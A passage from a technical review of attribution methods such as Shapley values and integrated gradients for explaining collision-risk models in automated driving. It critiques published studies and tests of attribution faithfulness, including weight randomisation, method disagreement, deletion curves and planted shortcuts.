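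SafeDQN takes in a flat list of numbers, so it has no link to cut. The nearest equivalent is to replace a car's numbers with the filler values the network received in training when that place was empty. The baseline can also keep the ego vehicle's speed, position and lane from the real scene. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a similar approach for loan decisions, using a baseline with the applicant's own age to focus the explanation on things the applicant can change. With this baseline, the cars' scores would add up to the risk of the real scene minus the risk of the same road without other cars. Shapley values with one player per car suit this baseline better than integrated gradients, because there is no meaningful halfway point between a car and no car.

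Makansi and colleagues' method also differs from most in that it attributes the forecast's error rather than the forecast itself, so a neighbour gets credit for making the forecast more accurate. Computing the error requires knowing what happened next. The method suits their aim of explaining why a model performs well, but it is less suitable for checking whether a risk estimator relies on the wrong things, because a shortcut that improves accuracy on the data would also get credit.

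Each scene's summary score is the highest score among the nearby cars instead of the average. Usually only a few nearby cars have any real influence, and averaging would dilute their scores.

### Whether to keep the signs

SafeDQN's attribution pictures colour each car on a scale from black or dark purple (unimportant) to orange (important). The scale has no separate colour for a car that lowers the estimate.

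Signed sums preserve completeness, and an engineer needs them to check the directions on an expectation sheet. However, positive and negative contributions can cancel. If a car's position contributes +0.30 and its speed −0.28, the car's score is 0.02, and it looks as unimportant as a car the network barely used.

Adding the sizes of the scores without their signs gives that car 0.58. But these totals no longer add up to a meaningful quantity, and small, meaningless scores can accumulate into a large total. A car whose five inputs each score either 0.05 or -0.05 gets 0.25. Both totals are easy to report, and a large gap between them is a reason to check the individual inputs.

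Treating the whole car as one player doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the last row of the table above, the car ahead would still score 0, because it contributes as much to the risk at the baseline as in the real scene. But removing that car would lower the risk by the full 0.40.

### Inputs that can't change separately

Some inputs are calculated from others. For example, time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. If an attribution method changes one of these three values but not the others, the result is a scene that can't exist, and the network's output for it may be arbitrary.

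*Assessing and Explaining Collision Risk in Dynamic Environments for Autonomous Driving Safety* (Nahata, Omeiza and colleagues, 2021) describes risk models with many inputs that are tied to one another. Nahata and colleagues trained decision trees and random forests, which combine many trees, on recordings from Lyft's automated cars. The models predict whether an agent will be within 10 metres of the ego vehicle after 1, 3 or 5 seconds. Their inputs include the distance, the relative velocity, two versions of time to collision, and 14 measures of how the agent's edges move across the ego vehicle's field of view. Nahata and colleagues explained individual predictions with Tree SHAP, a fast way to calculate Shapley values for tree models.

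Suppose a car is 30 metres away and the ego vehicle is closing on it at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. In the baseline, the car is 60 metres away and the closing speed is 5 metres per second, so the time to collision is 12 seconds. One of the inputs on which Baseline Shapley evaluates the model combines the real gap of 30 metres with the baseline's closing speed of 5 metres per second and time to collision of 12 seconds. But that gap and speed give a time to collision of 6 seconds, not 12. No recording contains this combination, so nothing in training determined what the model should return for it.

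Integrated gradients have the same difficulty. Halfway along the path from a zero baseline to this scene, the gap is 15 metres and the closing speed is 5 metres per second, so the time to collision should still be 3 seconds, but the path sets that input to 1.5 seconds. SafeDQN's redundant distance input may avoid this problem. If the scaling maps zero to zero, position and distance change in proportion along the path and stay consistent.

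For a neural network, one remedy is to treat the calculation of time to collision as the model's first step and compute attributions only for the gap and the closing speed, so that time to collision never changes separately from them. Another is to treat each car as a single player and switch all its inputs together, which removes impossible combinations of inputs within that car. Aas and colleagues propose adding up the scores for each group of dependent inputs, which makes the result easier to read but leaves the impossible scenes in the calculation.

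The inputs for each car still depend on the ego vehicle, because SafeDQN's network receives the other cars' speeds relative to the ego vehicle's speed. If only the ego vehicle's speed is changed from 10 to 5 metres per second, the unchanged relative speeds imply that every other car is also moving 5 metres per second slower.

### The dispute over filling in missing inputs

Many Shapley methods fill in the missing inputs with values from recorded data instead of a fixed baseline. The marginal approach takes these values from any recorded scene, while the conditional approach takes them only from scenes that agree with the known inputs. For example, if the known inputs describe the car ahead crawling in a jam, the marginal approach may surround it with fast traffic, whereas the conditional approach will surround it with other slow cars.

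Lundberg and Lee, who popularised Shapley values for explaining models in 2017, defined them with the conditional approach but approximated them with the marginal one because it was easier to compute. Aas and colleagues warn that this approximation, which treats inputs as independent, "may give very wrong explanations" when inputs depend on one another, even for a simple linear model. They developed better approximations of the conditional version.

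Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, replied that the approximation was already right and that improving it was a mistake. Their main example can be adapted to driving. Let x₁ be 1 if the car ahead is braking and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if its brake lights are on and 0 otherwise. The two are always equal in the data, and each value occurs half the time. The estimator returns x₁ and ignores x₂.

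When the car ahead is braking, the estimate is 1 and the average estimate is 0.5, so the inputs share the difference of 0.5. The conditional approach gives x₂ credit whenever it comes first, because the lights being on is enough to infer that the car is braking. Each input therefore gets 0.25. The marginal approach gives 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

Janzing and colleagues argue that to learn how the estimator uses an input, one should set that input and draw the others from their usual distribution, regardless of how the cars are linked on the road. Their reason is that the brake lights and the braking, though linked on the road, enter the estimator as separate numbers, and anyone can change one without changing the other.

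Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a real model. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten inputs, and the trained model did not use seven of them. The conditional approach still gave those seven inputs non-zero scores.

They also describe a problem with continuous measurements. If every value in a scene occurs only once in the data, any single input identifies the scene. Whichever input comes first receives all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every input the same score. Driving data would often have this problem, because a gap of 31.27 metres, for example, will rarely occur twice. Counting similar values as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how similar two values must be to match.

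The marginal approach also has a weakness. Suppose we change the brake-light example so that the estimator returns 3 when the car ahead is braking with its brake lights off, which never happens in the data, and still returns x₁ in every other case. Its output is unchanged on every real scene, yet the marginal approach now gives x₁ a score of 1.0 and x₂ a score of −0.5. These scores describe the function correctly, but they largely reflect its behaviour in a situation that the ego vehicle may never meet.

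Researchers haven't settled how to fill in the missing inputs. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) repeats the argument that only the conditional approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls that approach standard. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists another option, which is to fill in the missing inputs according to the causal links between them. For traffic, that would require a model of how drivers react to one another.

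Janzing and colleagues have the better argument for checking which cars a risk estimator relies on. The conditional approach measures what each car reveals about the estimate, so it can credit a car in the next lane that the network ignores, just because that car moves at the same speed as the car ahead. The model can then appear to rely on sensible cars when it doesn't. Removing whole cars also avoids most of the impossible combinations that count against the marginal approach, but those involving several cars remain. For example, a queue with its second car missing is unusual, and the network may not have learned how to handle it.

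## What risk models have been found to rely on

Most studies of trained risk models rank types of input, such as distance or speed, over a whole dataset. The ranking depends on the label, the inputs the model received and the scenes averaged over, so the same input can rank first in two models for unrelated reasons. Fewer studies, including SafeDQN's, look at which car an estimate depends on.

### SafeDQN and the cars that may cross its path

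Schmidt and colleagues trained SafeDQN four times in each of six scenarios, producing 24 drivers. They report that many of these drivers sensibly relied on close cars that might cross their path, and they published one picture of a roundabout as evidence. They don't say how many drivers they mean by "many", how many scenes they looked at, or what the other drivers relied on. In the paper's conclusion, they drop the word "many" and say that the estimators use "overall sensible information on nearby cars".

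A roundabout also makes it hard to tell whether the model responds to closeness or to danger, because the cars about to cross the ego vehicle's path are usually among the nearest. A better test would use many scenes like the left turn on the expectation sheet and count how often the dangerous car scores higher than the nearer parked one.

The accuracy figures are much more complete:

| Scenario | Cost recall | Cost precision |
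|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Right turn | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Roundabout | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Motorway, merging | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Motorway, plain driving | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Motorway, splitting | 0.81 | 0.97 |

The high precision values are a little odd, because an alarm a few steps before a crash counts as false. If a crash became unavoidable three steps ahead, a correct Q_C would be about 0.98, 0.99 and 1 on those steps, so any ordinary threshold would flag all three actions and precision would be about a third. A precision of 0.97 therefore suggests either that the car could nearly always avoid a crash until the last step, or that the estimate rose above the threshold only at that step. Either way, the figures don't test the smaller estimates a few seconds earlier, which an engineer would most want to trace to particular cars.

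The roundabout in the picture is one of five scenarios in which SafeDQN had no crashes during evaluation. In the sixth, plain motorway driving, it crashed in 18% of evaluation drives, even though Schmidt and colleagues took these results from the safer stages of training. Attributions from the motorway scenario would be more useful, because they might show which cars set off the false alarms.

Schmidt and colleagues also noticed that the utility and risk estimates were fairly sensitive to small changes in the input, though they give no numbers. They point out that this can be reasonable, since a small difference in position sometimes decides whether two paths cross, but that it could also lead to wrong decisions. By completeness, if the estimate jumps between two nearly identical inputs, some of the scores must jump too, so a picture of the scores at one moment may not hold for the next.

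### A label made of distance

Nahata and colleagues used 300 scenes from Lyft's automated cars to rank a random forest's inputs by how much each helped it classify agents as high or low risk. Relative distance and planar time to collision ranked highest. The planar measure handles vehicles approaching from any direction and assumes constant acceleration instead of constant speed.

Both are sensible inputs for a risk model, but the label is itself based on distance. An agent counts as high risk if it will be under 10 metres away after 1, 3 or 5 seconds, and the obvious predictor of its distance in one second is its distance now. An agent 25 metres away is high risk at the one-second horizon only if the gap shrinks by 15 metres in that second, which takes a closing speed of 54 kilometres per hour. Current distance nearly determines the label for most agents, so a forest would predict badly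 without it. The ranking shows that the forest learned to predict the label, but it gives little evidence about whether the forest can recognise danger.

Nahata and colleagues also trained models to predict a graded risk score, which they again calculated from the future distance. In one scene they explain, the ego vehicle is standing still and the one-second model predicts a risk of 0.49 for a slow agent. That score is reasonable as a measure of how close the agent will be, but it looks high as an estimate of danger, since slow traffic often passes close to stationary cars.

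The conditions listed for that estimate concern the speeds of the two vehicles and one of the 14 loom rates, which measure the movement of the agent's edges. The conditions don't include distance, even though it ranks first over the whole dataset, so a ranking averaged over a dataset doesn't show which inputs produced a particular estimate.

The 14 loom rates carry much of the same information, so a forest can spread its reliance across them, and each can rank low even if they matter a great deal as a group. Distance could outrank each loom rate and still contribute less than all 14 together. The ranking also mostly describes cars, which make up 91% of the recorded instances of cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

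The forest's AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen high-risk case above a low-risk one, fell at longer horizons, from 0.98 at one second to 0.92 at three and 0.88 at five. Nahata and colleagues attribute this to drivers changing their speed and direction in ways that are hard to predict. The same decline would also occur if the forest relied on the current distance, which becomes less informative as the agents move. Ranking the inputs separately for each horizon would help test this. If closing motion ranked above distance at five seconds, that would be some evidence that the forest had learned where agents were heading.

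They also describe a left turn in which the nearer of two cars will pass before the ego vehicle arrives, but the farther one may reach the crossing point at the same time as the ego vehicle. Scores for individual scenes like this would be better evidence of how well the forest recognizes danger than the overall ranking is.

### Felt risk as it rises and falls

The perceived-risk study by He and colleagues has a much stronger design. They computed Shapley values for a network with 36 motion inputs, using only events left out of training. The 105 scripted events covered four motorway situations: a car ahead braking hard, a car merging and then braking, a car moving over from the next lane, and the ego vehicle itself merging.

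He and colleagues sorted every moment into one of nine states, based on whether felt risk was low, medium or high and whether it was falling, stable or rising. They also sorted the inputs into conflict cues (such as relative speed, acceleration and the braking needed to avoid a crash) and stability cues (such as spacing and the vehicles' speeds). For each moment, they calculated each group's share of the total absolute Shapley value.

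At medium risk, conflict cues made up 42.5% of the total while risk was stable and 58.2% while it was rising. At high risk, the shares were 40.0% and 59.1%. Within events, the conflict share was a median of 12.8 percentage points higher while risk was rising than while it was stable (95% interval 8.3 to 24.0). The stability share was 10.1 points higher while risk was falling than while it was rising. Averaging over whole drives would have hidden both differences.

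Before interpreting the shares, He and colleagues checked whether each input moved the predicted risk in the expected direction. The predicted risk tended to rise with a greater need for braking, a shorter distance and a higher speed for a given margin. Other studies should also check this first, because a large share would mean little if the input pushed the estimate the wrong way.

They also tested whether the network concentrated on fewer inputs as risk grew. It did, but only slightly, and one input did not generally take over in dangerous moments. For each extra point of felt risk on the ten-point scale, the share of the largest input rose by about 1.1 percentage points in the median event.

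The way the training labels were made may explain part of the shift towards conflict cues. He and colleagues reconstructed the curves of felt risk by assuming that risk rises at scripted moments, such as when another car starts to brake or change lane, and used people's ratings to set the size of each rise. Conflict cues such as relative speed and the need for braking start to change at those same moments. A network trained on these curves could therefore learn to use conflict cues during the rise, regardless of when people actually felt the risk increase.

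A separate simulator study gives this assumption some support. Curves reconstructed in the same way from three ratings followed people's continuous ratings fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.72 over nine events. But all nine events came from just one of the four situations, and He and colleagues warn against using the curves to claim exactly when a peak occurs within a clip.

The two families also overlap. The braking needed to avoid a crash depends on the gap as well as the closing speed, so some information about spacing counts as conflict. Because the script specifies which car causes the trouble, the results show which kinds of motion the network used but provide little evidence about whether it would pick out the right car in ordinary traffic.

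### When higher speed lowers the estimate

Two other studies found that speed was the most important input and that higher speed was associated with lower risk. The car-following trends seem to conflict with this result because they apply only when everything else is held fixed, while in recorded traffic other conditions vary too.

*A Short-Term Risk Prediction Method Based on In-Vehicle Perception Data* (2025) describes a model for driver-assistance systems, trained on 90 drives along a route of city roads, expressways and motorway around Wuhan. The model, a set of boosted decision trees, uses 1.2 seconds of driving data to predict whether a risky event will happen 1.6 seconds later. It detected 90.2% of the risky events, and 85.7% of its alarms were correct. Ranked by Shapley values, the most influential inputs were mean speed, mean throttle position and maximum inverse time to collision,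 which is 1 divided by time to collision and so rises as a collision gets closer.

Inverse time to collision has an advantage in this ranking because the label uses it. The thresholds for a risky event were an inverse time to collision of 0.86 per second, or about 1.2 seconds to impact, and braking at 2.6 metres per second squared. A high value shortly before the event often means that inverse time to collision was already rising towards its threshold.

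The study suggests that higher speed lowered the predicted risk because the motorway sections had simpler conditions, less traffic and fewer risky events. If so, the model is using speed as a proxy for road type. Computing the attributions separately for each road type would test this explanation. The study also proposes training separate models for different driving conditions.

Throttle position is a more worrying input because the model may be detecting the driver's reaction as much as the hazard. Drivers who see trouble ahead ease off the accelerator before braking hard, and hard braking is part of the label. The study interprets the low throttle values as a sign that most drivers were aware of the coming risk. Drivers who haven't noticed the hazard would still be pressing the accelerator, so the model could underestimate their risk, even though a warning would help them most. The study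 doesn't test whether this happens.

The study also trained the model on each group of inputs separately. Information about the surroundings gave the best predictions, followed by the driver's actions and then the vehicle's own motion. This is consistent with throttle ranking above inverse time to collision in the full model, because training on one group measures how much information that group contains, while an attribution measures how much the model used an input when it had all the others as well.

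Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle-group-based Crash Risk Prediction and Interpretation on Highways*, predicted risk for groups of vehicles using about three hours of drone video from an urban highway. Two vehicles belonged to the same group if a sudden brake or cut-in by one would force the other to slow sharply, according to a standard car-following model. A group counted as high-risk if any pair of vehicles in it had a time to collision below 1.5 seconds.

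Zhu and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which uses averages over a group of vehicles, and a graph neural network, which receives each vehicle separately along with the current inverse time to collision between pairs of vehicles. Both reached an AUC above 0.93 when predicting one second ahead. They explained the graph network with GNNExplainer, a method that learns which vehicles and inputs are needed to preserve a network's prediction. Of the top 10% of the resulting scores, more than half were for speed, followed by lane changes and acceleration.

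This ranking leaves out some obvious candidates. Zhu and colleagues excluded each vehicle's lane and position as mere location markers, although the network could use them to work out how tightly packed the vehicles were. The current inverse time to collision is also missing, because it describes a pair of vehicles and the ranking covers only inputs that describe one. In the logistic regression, which included current risk alongside the other inputs, current risk had the clearest statistical effect. This isn't surprising, since a group that is dangerous now will often be dangerous a second later.

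Zhu and colleagues attribute the effect of speed to congestion. Most of the traffic in their data was congested, and vehicles in slow traffic are closer together. The logistic regression had no input for spacing or density, so average speed served as a proxy for them. If the average gap had also been an input, the coefficient on speed might have been much smaller or even changed sign.

Their check on the direction of the effect has a flaw. They set a vehicle's speed to zero in the network's input, treated this as slowing the vehicle down, and observed how the output changed. But they had already standardised the inputs, which normally makes zero the average, so for a vehicle slower than average this would have increased its speed. Lower speed also went with higher risk in the logistic regression, so the conclusion may well be right, but the test on the graph network is weak evidence for it.

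In groups of 8 to 15 vehicles, the highest-scoring inputs for predicting a high-risk group belonged mostly to vehicles near the front, while those for predicting a rise in the number of dangerous pairs belonged mostly to vehicles near the middle. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because braking at the front passes back through the group, and a vehicle in the middle affects several neighbours at once. This fits the earlier example of the queue.

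### Forecasting networks that ignored their neighbours

A network can also predict well while making almost no use of surrounding traffic. Makansi and colleagues examined three published path-forecasting networks (Social-STGCNN, Trajectron++ and PECNet) and their own strengthened version of Trajectron++. The designers had attributed the networks' accuracy partly to reasoning about interactions.

Three of the datasets were standard: ETH-UCY, with 1,536 pedestrians; the Stanford Drone Dataset (SDD), with over 11,000 pedestrians, cyclists, cars and others on a university campus; and nuScenes, with driving recorded in Boston and Singapore. On all three, the past movement of the target, the road user whose path the network was forecasting, contributed by far the most to accuracy. The target's neighbours contributed almost nothing, about the same as agents added at random.

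The fourth dataset, SportVU, contains the movements of professional basketball players and the ball. There the neighbours contributed a good deal, although the target's own past still came first. The forecasting errors with and without neighbours show the same difference. These are for Trajectron++:

| Dataset | Error with neighbours | Error without neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY | 0.30 | 0.31 |
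| SDD | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| nuScenes | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| SportVU | 4.86 | 6.62 |

The error is the average distance between the true path and the best of several forecasts. The scales differ between datasets, so errors can be compared only within a row. Removing the neighbours raised the error by 36% in basketball and hardly at all in the other datasets.

The strengthened network cut the nuScenes error from 0.49 to 0.26, but its error was still 0.26 without neighbours, so the improvement is not evidence of better reasoning about other road users. In basketball, the same network's error rose from 4.78 to 7.49 without neighbours, so it was able to learn interactions. Makansi and colleagues conclude that the standard datasets are poorly suited to testing whether a network has learned them.

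To summarise the neighbours' contributions, they defined a social interaction score:

social interaction score = average over scenes of max φ_j

Here φ_j is the Shapley value of neighbour j, measured by how much it improves the forecast, and the maximum is over all neighbours in the scene. Suppose a scene has ten neighbours, of which one contributes 0.50 and the others nothing. The average is 0.05, the same as if each neighbour contributed 0.05, while the maximum is 0.50. Neighbours also change from scene to scene, so an individual neighbour's contribution can't be meaningfully averaged over a dataset the way the contribution of the target's own past can.

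Taking the maximum solves the problem only within a scene. The score still averages over scenes, which can hide a rare interaction. If a neighbour contributes 0.50 in one scene out of fifty and nothing in the rest, the score is 0.01. A network that used its neighbours only in the few scenes where they mattered could look much like one that never used them. The moments that matter most to a risk estimator are rare, so it would be better to report the score separately for dangerous scenes, or to show the distribution of the scene maxima.

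The method measures how much each input contributes to the forecast's accuracy, so a neighbour that changes the forecast without improving it gets no credit. A score near zero is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that neighbours don't affect the network's output. *Importance is in your attention* and *Causal Agents*, both from the following year, suggest that some forecasting networks do respond to other agents, perhaps even irrelevant ones.

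Makansi and colleagues add that a small Shapley value doesn't prove that a neighbour had no effect on the target, because the network may have failed to learn the effect. If other evidence shows that the neighbour affected the target, a value near zero suggests that the network missed it.

These findings all concern networks that forecast paths. A road user who keeps moving smoothly is easy to forecast from past movement alone, but a collision involves somebody else, so a risk estimator should depend more on information about the other agents. It might still estimate some of the risk without that information, because the ego vehicle's own speed and throttle reflect what its driver has already seen. In the driver-assistance model, these two inputs ranked above the direct measure of danger from the car ahead.

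### Why the same inputs keep coming first

Closeness or closing motion ranks near the top in most of these studies, whether measured as distance, time to collision, its inverse or the braking needed to avoid a crash. Speed ranks there nearly as often, but the direction of its link to risk varies. Higher speed raised felt risk in the scripted motorway events, where He and colleagues deliberately varied spacing and braking. It lowered predicted risk in the drives around Wuhan and in the drone video, where slow traffic was also dense or complicated. A model moved from one of these settings to another could rely on speed, as expected, but in the wrong direction.

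The models' agreement on closeness is weak evidence that closeness causes danger, because several of their labels are computed from it. Nahata and colleagues' label is a future distance, and the driver-assistance and vehicle-group labels both use inverse time to collision, so the three models' results are not independent confirmation. Li and colleagues similarly point out that risk scores used in place of crashes depend mainly on the assumptions behind them, since nobody has calibrated the scores directly against observed collisions.

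It helps to compare Nahata and colleagues' forest with a simple rule that uses only current distance. If the rule predicts their label almost as well, we learn very little from distance ranking first among the forest's inputs. If the forest does much better, it is worth finding out which other inputs account for the difference. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) made a similar comparison for camera-based planners and found that, on two planners, statistics drawn from attributions predicted collisions better than ten simple measurements of the scene.

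The choice of inputs can reorder a ranking just as much. *Real-Time Driver Safety Scoring Through Inverse Crash Probability Modeling* (2026) describes a crash-risk model with 64 inputs in which poor lighting ranked first, with an average Shapley value of 0.159, and rush hour scored only 0.004. Other inputs, such as the hour and whether it was night, carried most of the same information as rush hour. When the researchers removed the correlated inputs and kept a few broad factors, rush hour ranked first under all four ranking methods they tried. Different methods can therefore agree on a ranking that still depends on which inputs were included.

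Unlike the other models, SafeDQN learned risk from simulated crashes, with no measure of closeness in the cost. If its estimates do depend on the cars that may cross its path, the network must have learned that from the crashes. That would be the most informative result of the group, but it is also the only one supported by just a single picture.

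## Testing whether the attribution can be trusted

If an attribution gives the parked car in the left-turn scene the highest score, the estimator may rely on the parked car, or the estimator may be sound and the attribution wrong. An engineer would retrain the estimator in the first case and change the attribution method in the second. Scores that look sensible can also be wrong, because an attribution can give the oncoming car A the highest score even when the estimator doesn't use it.

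Faithfulness is how well an attribution matches what the model computes, whether or not it looks plausible to a person. An expectation sheet can't measure faithfulness, because it lists what the model should rely on. Adding an irrelevant car to a scene isn't enough to establish faithfulness either. Makansi and colleagues added random agents from other scenes or moments and expected the agents' Shapley values to be close to zero. A high value could mean that the network reacts to an agent it should ignore, or that the attribution method assigns importance to an agent the network does ignore. To tell which is happening, the engineer needs tests that change the weights, the method, the inputs or the training data.

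### Randomising the weights

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers should change the attribution a great deal. If the attribution barely changes, it didn't reflect what the network had learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map is a picture that highlights the pixels with high scores. The researchers randomised the layers one after another, starting nearest the output, and compared each new map with the original. They also randomised a single layer while keeping the rest unchanged. One of their measures was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

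Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps whether the network was trained or had random weights. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Plain gradients and GradCAM, which scores regions using one of the network's later layers, both passed the test.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a model's layers. In the attribution map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the sizes of the scores still correlated with the originals. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Their explanation is that integrated gradients roughly multiply each input by a gradient, so the input's pattern remains visible even when the gradient is random.

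An attribution picture can highlight the nearest cars even when the model has learned nothing. For example, an untrained linear estimator might receive one closeness value per car, 0.9 for a near car and 0.2 for a far one. With a baseline of zero, each car's attribution score is its closeness times a random weight. If both weights come from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the near car gets the larger score in absolute value in about 86% of such estimators. SafeDQN receives positions and distances instead of closeness, so there the effect could favour distant cars.

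To run the test on a risk estimator, an engineer can compute the per-car scores for a few hundred scenes, then repeat this with, say, 20 randomly initialised copies of the network. The method fails if the trained network's top-scoring car also ranks first in the random copies much more often than chance, which is one in five for a scene with five cars. The comparison should cover both signed and unsigned scores, since integrated gradients may fail only on the unsigned ones.

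Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels, trained a second network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The integrated gradients maps differed mainly in sign, and the shape of the handwritten digit remained visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one. This test can also be used on models without weights, such as Nahata and colleagues' random forest. If distance still ranked first in a forest trained on shuffled high-risk and low-risk labels, the original ranking would be little evidence of how distance relates to risk.

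Passing either test proves little, because the scores only have to depend on the weights or labels in some way. Plain gradients pass, yet when the output has levelled off they give a score of 0 even to the only input that matters. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) claims more than the weight test can support when it applies the test to a new image classifier and takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

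*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the rank correlation for integrated gradients dropped close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised, but noted that the result depends on how the weights are randomised. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to networks that locate objects in images. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out that the methods that failed in 2018 perform very well on other quality measures, so good scores on those measures can't replace this test.

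### When methods disagree

Two attribution methods often give different results for the same estimate. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results differ. The interviewees cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, but nearly all thought the exact values could not be compared between methods.

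Krishna and colleagues defined measures of how closely two attribution methods agree. Feature agreement is the fraction of the top k inputs that both methods share. Stricter versions also require the shared inputs to have the same rank, the same sign, or both. They then compared six methods, including integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of input sets.

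One network predicted criminal defendants' risk scores from seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of attribution methods, the two methods' rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that inputs near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. On a classifier of news stories, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On images, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was 0.001.

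Feature agreement can be high by chance when there are few inputs. Any two lists of five inputs chosen from the same seven share at least three, and two random lists share 71% of their inputs on average. In a scene with four cars, two random lists of the top two cars share one car on average. Reports of feature agreement should therefore always include the agreement expected by chance.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because a gradient describes the effect of a small change, while integrated gradients account for the difference from a baseline. In the earlier a·b + 0.1c example, integrated gradients gave closing speed a score of 0 against one baseline, even though raising it would have raised the risk. Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients and integrated gradients consistently disagreed in their data on defendants and loan applicants. Plain gradients agreed with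 SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input.

Agreement between similar methods is weak evidence that an attribution can be trusted. For a linear estimator with a zero baseline, integrated gradients and gradient times input always give the same result, even if zero is a poor baseline. A more informative test compares integrated gradients with Shapley values that treat each car as one player, using at least two baselines for each method.

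*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes another approach, training the model so that the explanation methods agree. This may make the model easier to explain, but the agreement then results from the training objective, so an engineer can't also use it to check the methods.

Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners online how they dealt with disagreements. In 86% of the responses, they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. When two methods disagree about a car's effect on a risk estimate, an engineer can do better by moving or removing that car and seeing how the estimate changes.

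### Insertion and deletion curves

A deletion curve tests whether the inputs an attribution ranks highest are the ones that most affect the model's output. The engineer removes the highest-scored input, runs the model, removes the next one, and continues until no inputs remain. If the ranking is faithful, the output falls early and the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds the highest-scored inputs first. With a faithful ranking, the output should rise early and the area be large.

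In an invented example, an estimator gives a scene a risk of 0.60. Car A contributes 0.45, cars B and D and the ego vehicle contribute 0.05 each, and parked car C contributes nothing. Removing the other cars one at a time in the order A, B, D, C gives risks of 0.60 (before any removal), 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, an average of 0.19. An attribution that wrongly ranked C first would give 0.60, 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, an average of 0.30.

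Shi, Li and colleagues, in *Traffic Scene-Informed Attribution of Autonomous Driving Decisions*, used two measures of this kind on a network that predicts whether a motorway driver will keep lane, move left or move right. The network receives 56 statistics for each of eight vehicles. Shi and colleagues removed the most relevant inputs first, where a low score is good, and separately the least relevant first, where a high score is good because the decision should survive. They proposed a variant of integrated gradients that follows a curved path from an optimised baseline, and then replaced parts of it:

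| Version | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.134 | 0.889 |
| Straight path | 0.171 | 0.808 |
| Zero baseline | 0.166 | 0.821 |
| Uniform noise as baseline | 0.174 | 0.794 |
| Gaussian noise as baseline | 0.162 | 0.781 |

The full method scores best on both measures, but they rank the zero and Gaussian noise baselines in opposite orders. The full method may also have a built-in advantage, because Shi and colleagues chose its baseline to change the network's decision, and removal curves measure how quickly that decision collapses.

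The result also depends on how the test removes inputs. In a related test, Shi and colleagues set inputs to zero or infinity. The network normally receives these values for an absent vehicle, which has a position of zero and an infinite gap ahead. If only some of a vehicle's inputs are replaced this way, the others still describe a vehicle that is present, and the output may fall because the network was never trained on that combination.

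Hooker and others tried to avoid this problem with Remove and Retrain, which trains a new model on data with the top-ranked inputs removed. The training data then has the same gaps as the test data, but the new model isn't the one the engineer wanted to check. It can learn to rely on other inputs that carry the same information.

Deletion curves can also penalise a correct ranking. If either of two cars alone would produce a risk of 0.60, the curve stays flat until the second is removed. Cars that lower the estimate cause a different problem, because removing them raises it. Removing cars in order of signed score at least takes out the risk-raising ones first.

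A good curve shows that the order of the inputs is roughly right, but the sizes of their scores may still be wrong. Shi and colleagues also measured how closely the scores tracked the effect of removing inputs. On that measure, where 1 is perfect, the full method reached 0.685 for the lane-change network.

### Planting a known shortcut

Nobody knows exactly what a trained network relies on, so there is usually no correct attribution to compare with. A planted shortcut partly solves this. The engineer adds a false cue to the training data, confirms that the network has learned it, and checks whether the attribution reveals it.

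In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs, so that networks would learn to rely on them. In the hand X-rays, they put a hospital tag on every image from children who had not reached puberty. Other networks learned a striped pattern or a blurred background instead. The researchers then added the cue to images that a network had put in other classes. A network counted as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with it, and as clean if fewer than 10% did.

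Next they compared attribution maps using an index of visual similarity, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. These are the results for integrated gradients and the hospital tag in the hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, compared with an ideal map that highlights only the tag | 0.67 |
| Shortcut network and clean network, both on untagged images | 0.35 |
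| Clean network on tagged images, compared with the same ideal map | 0.46 |

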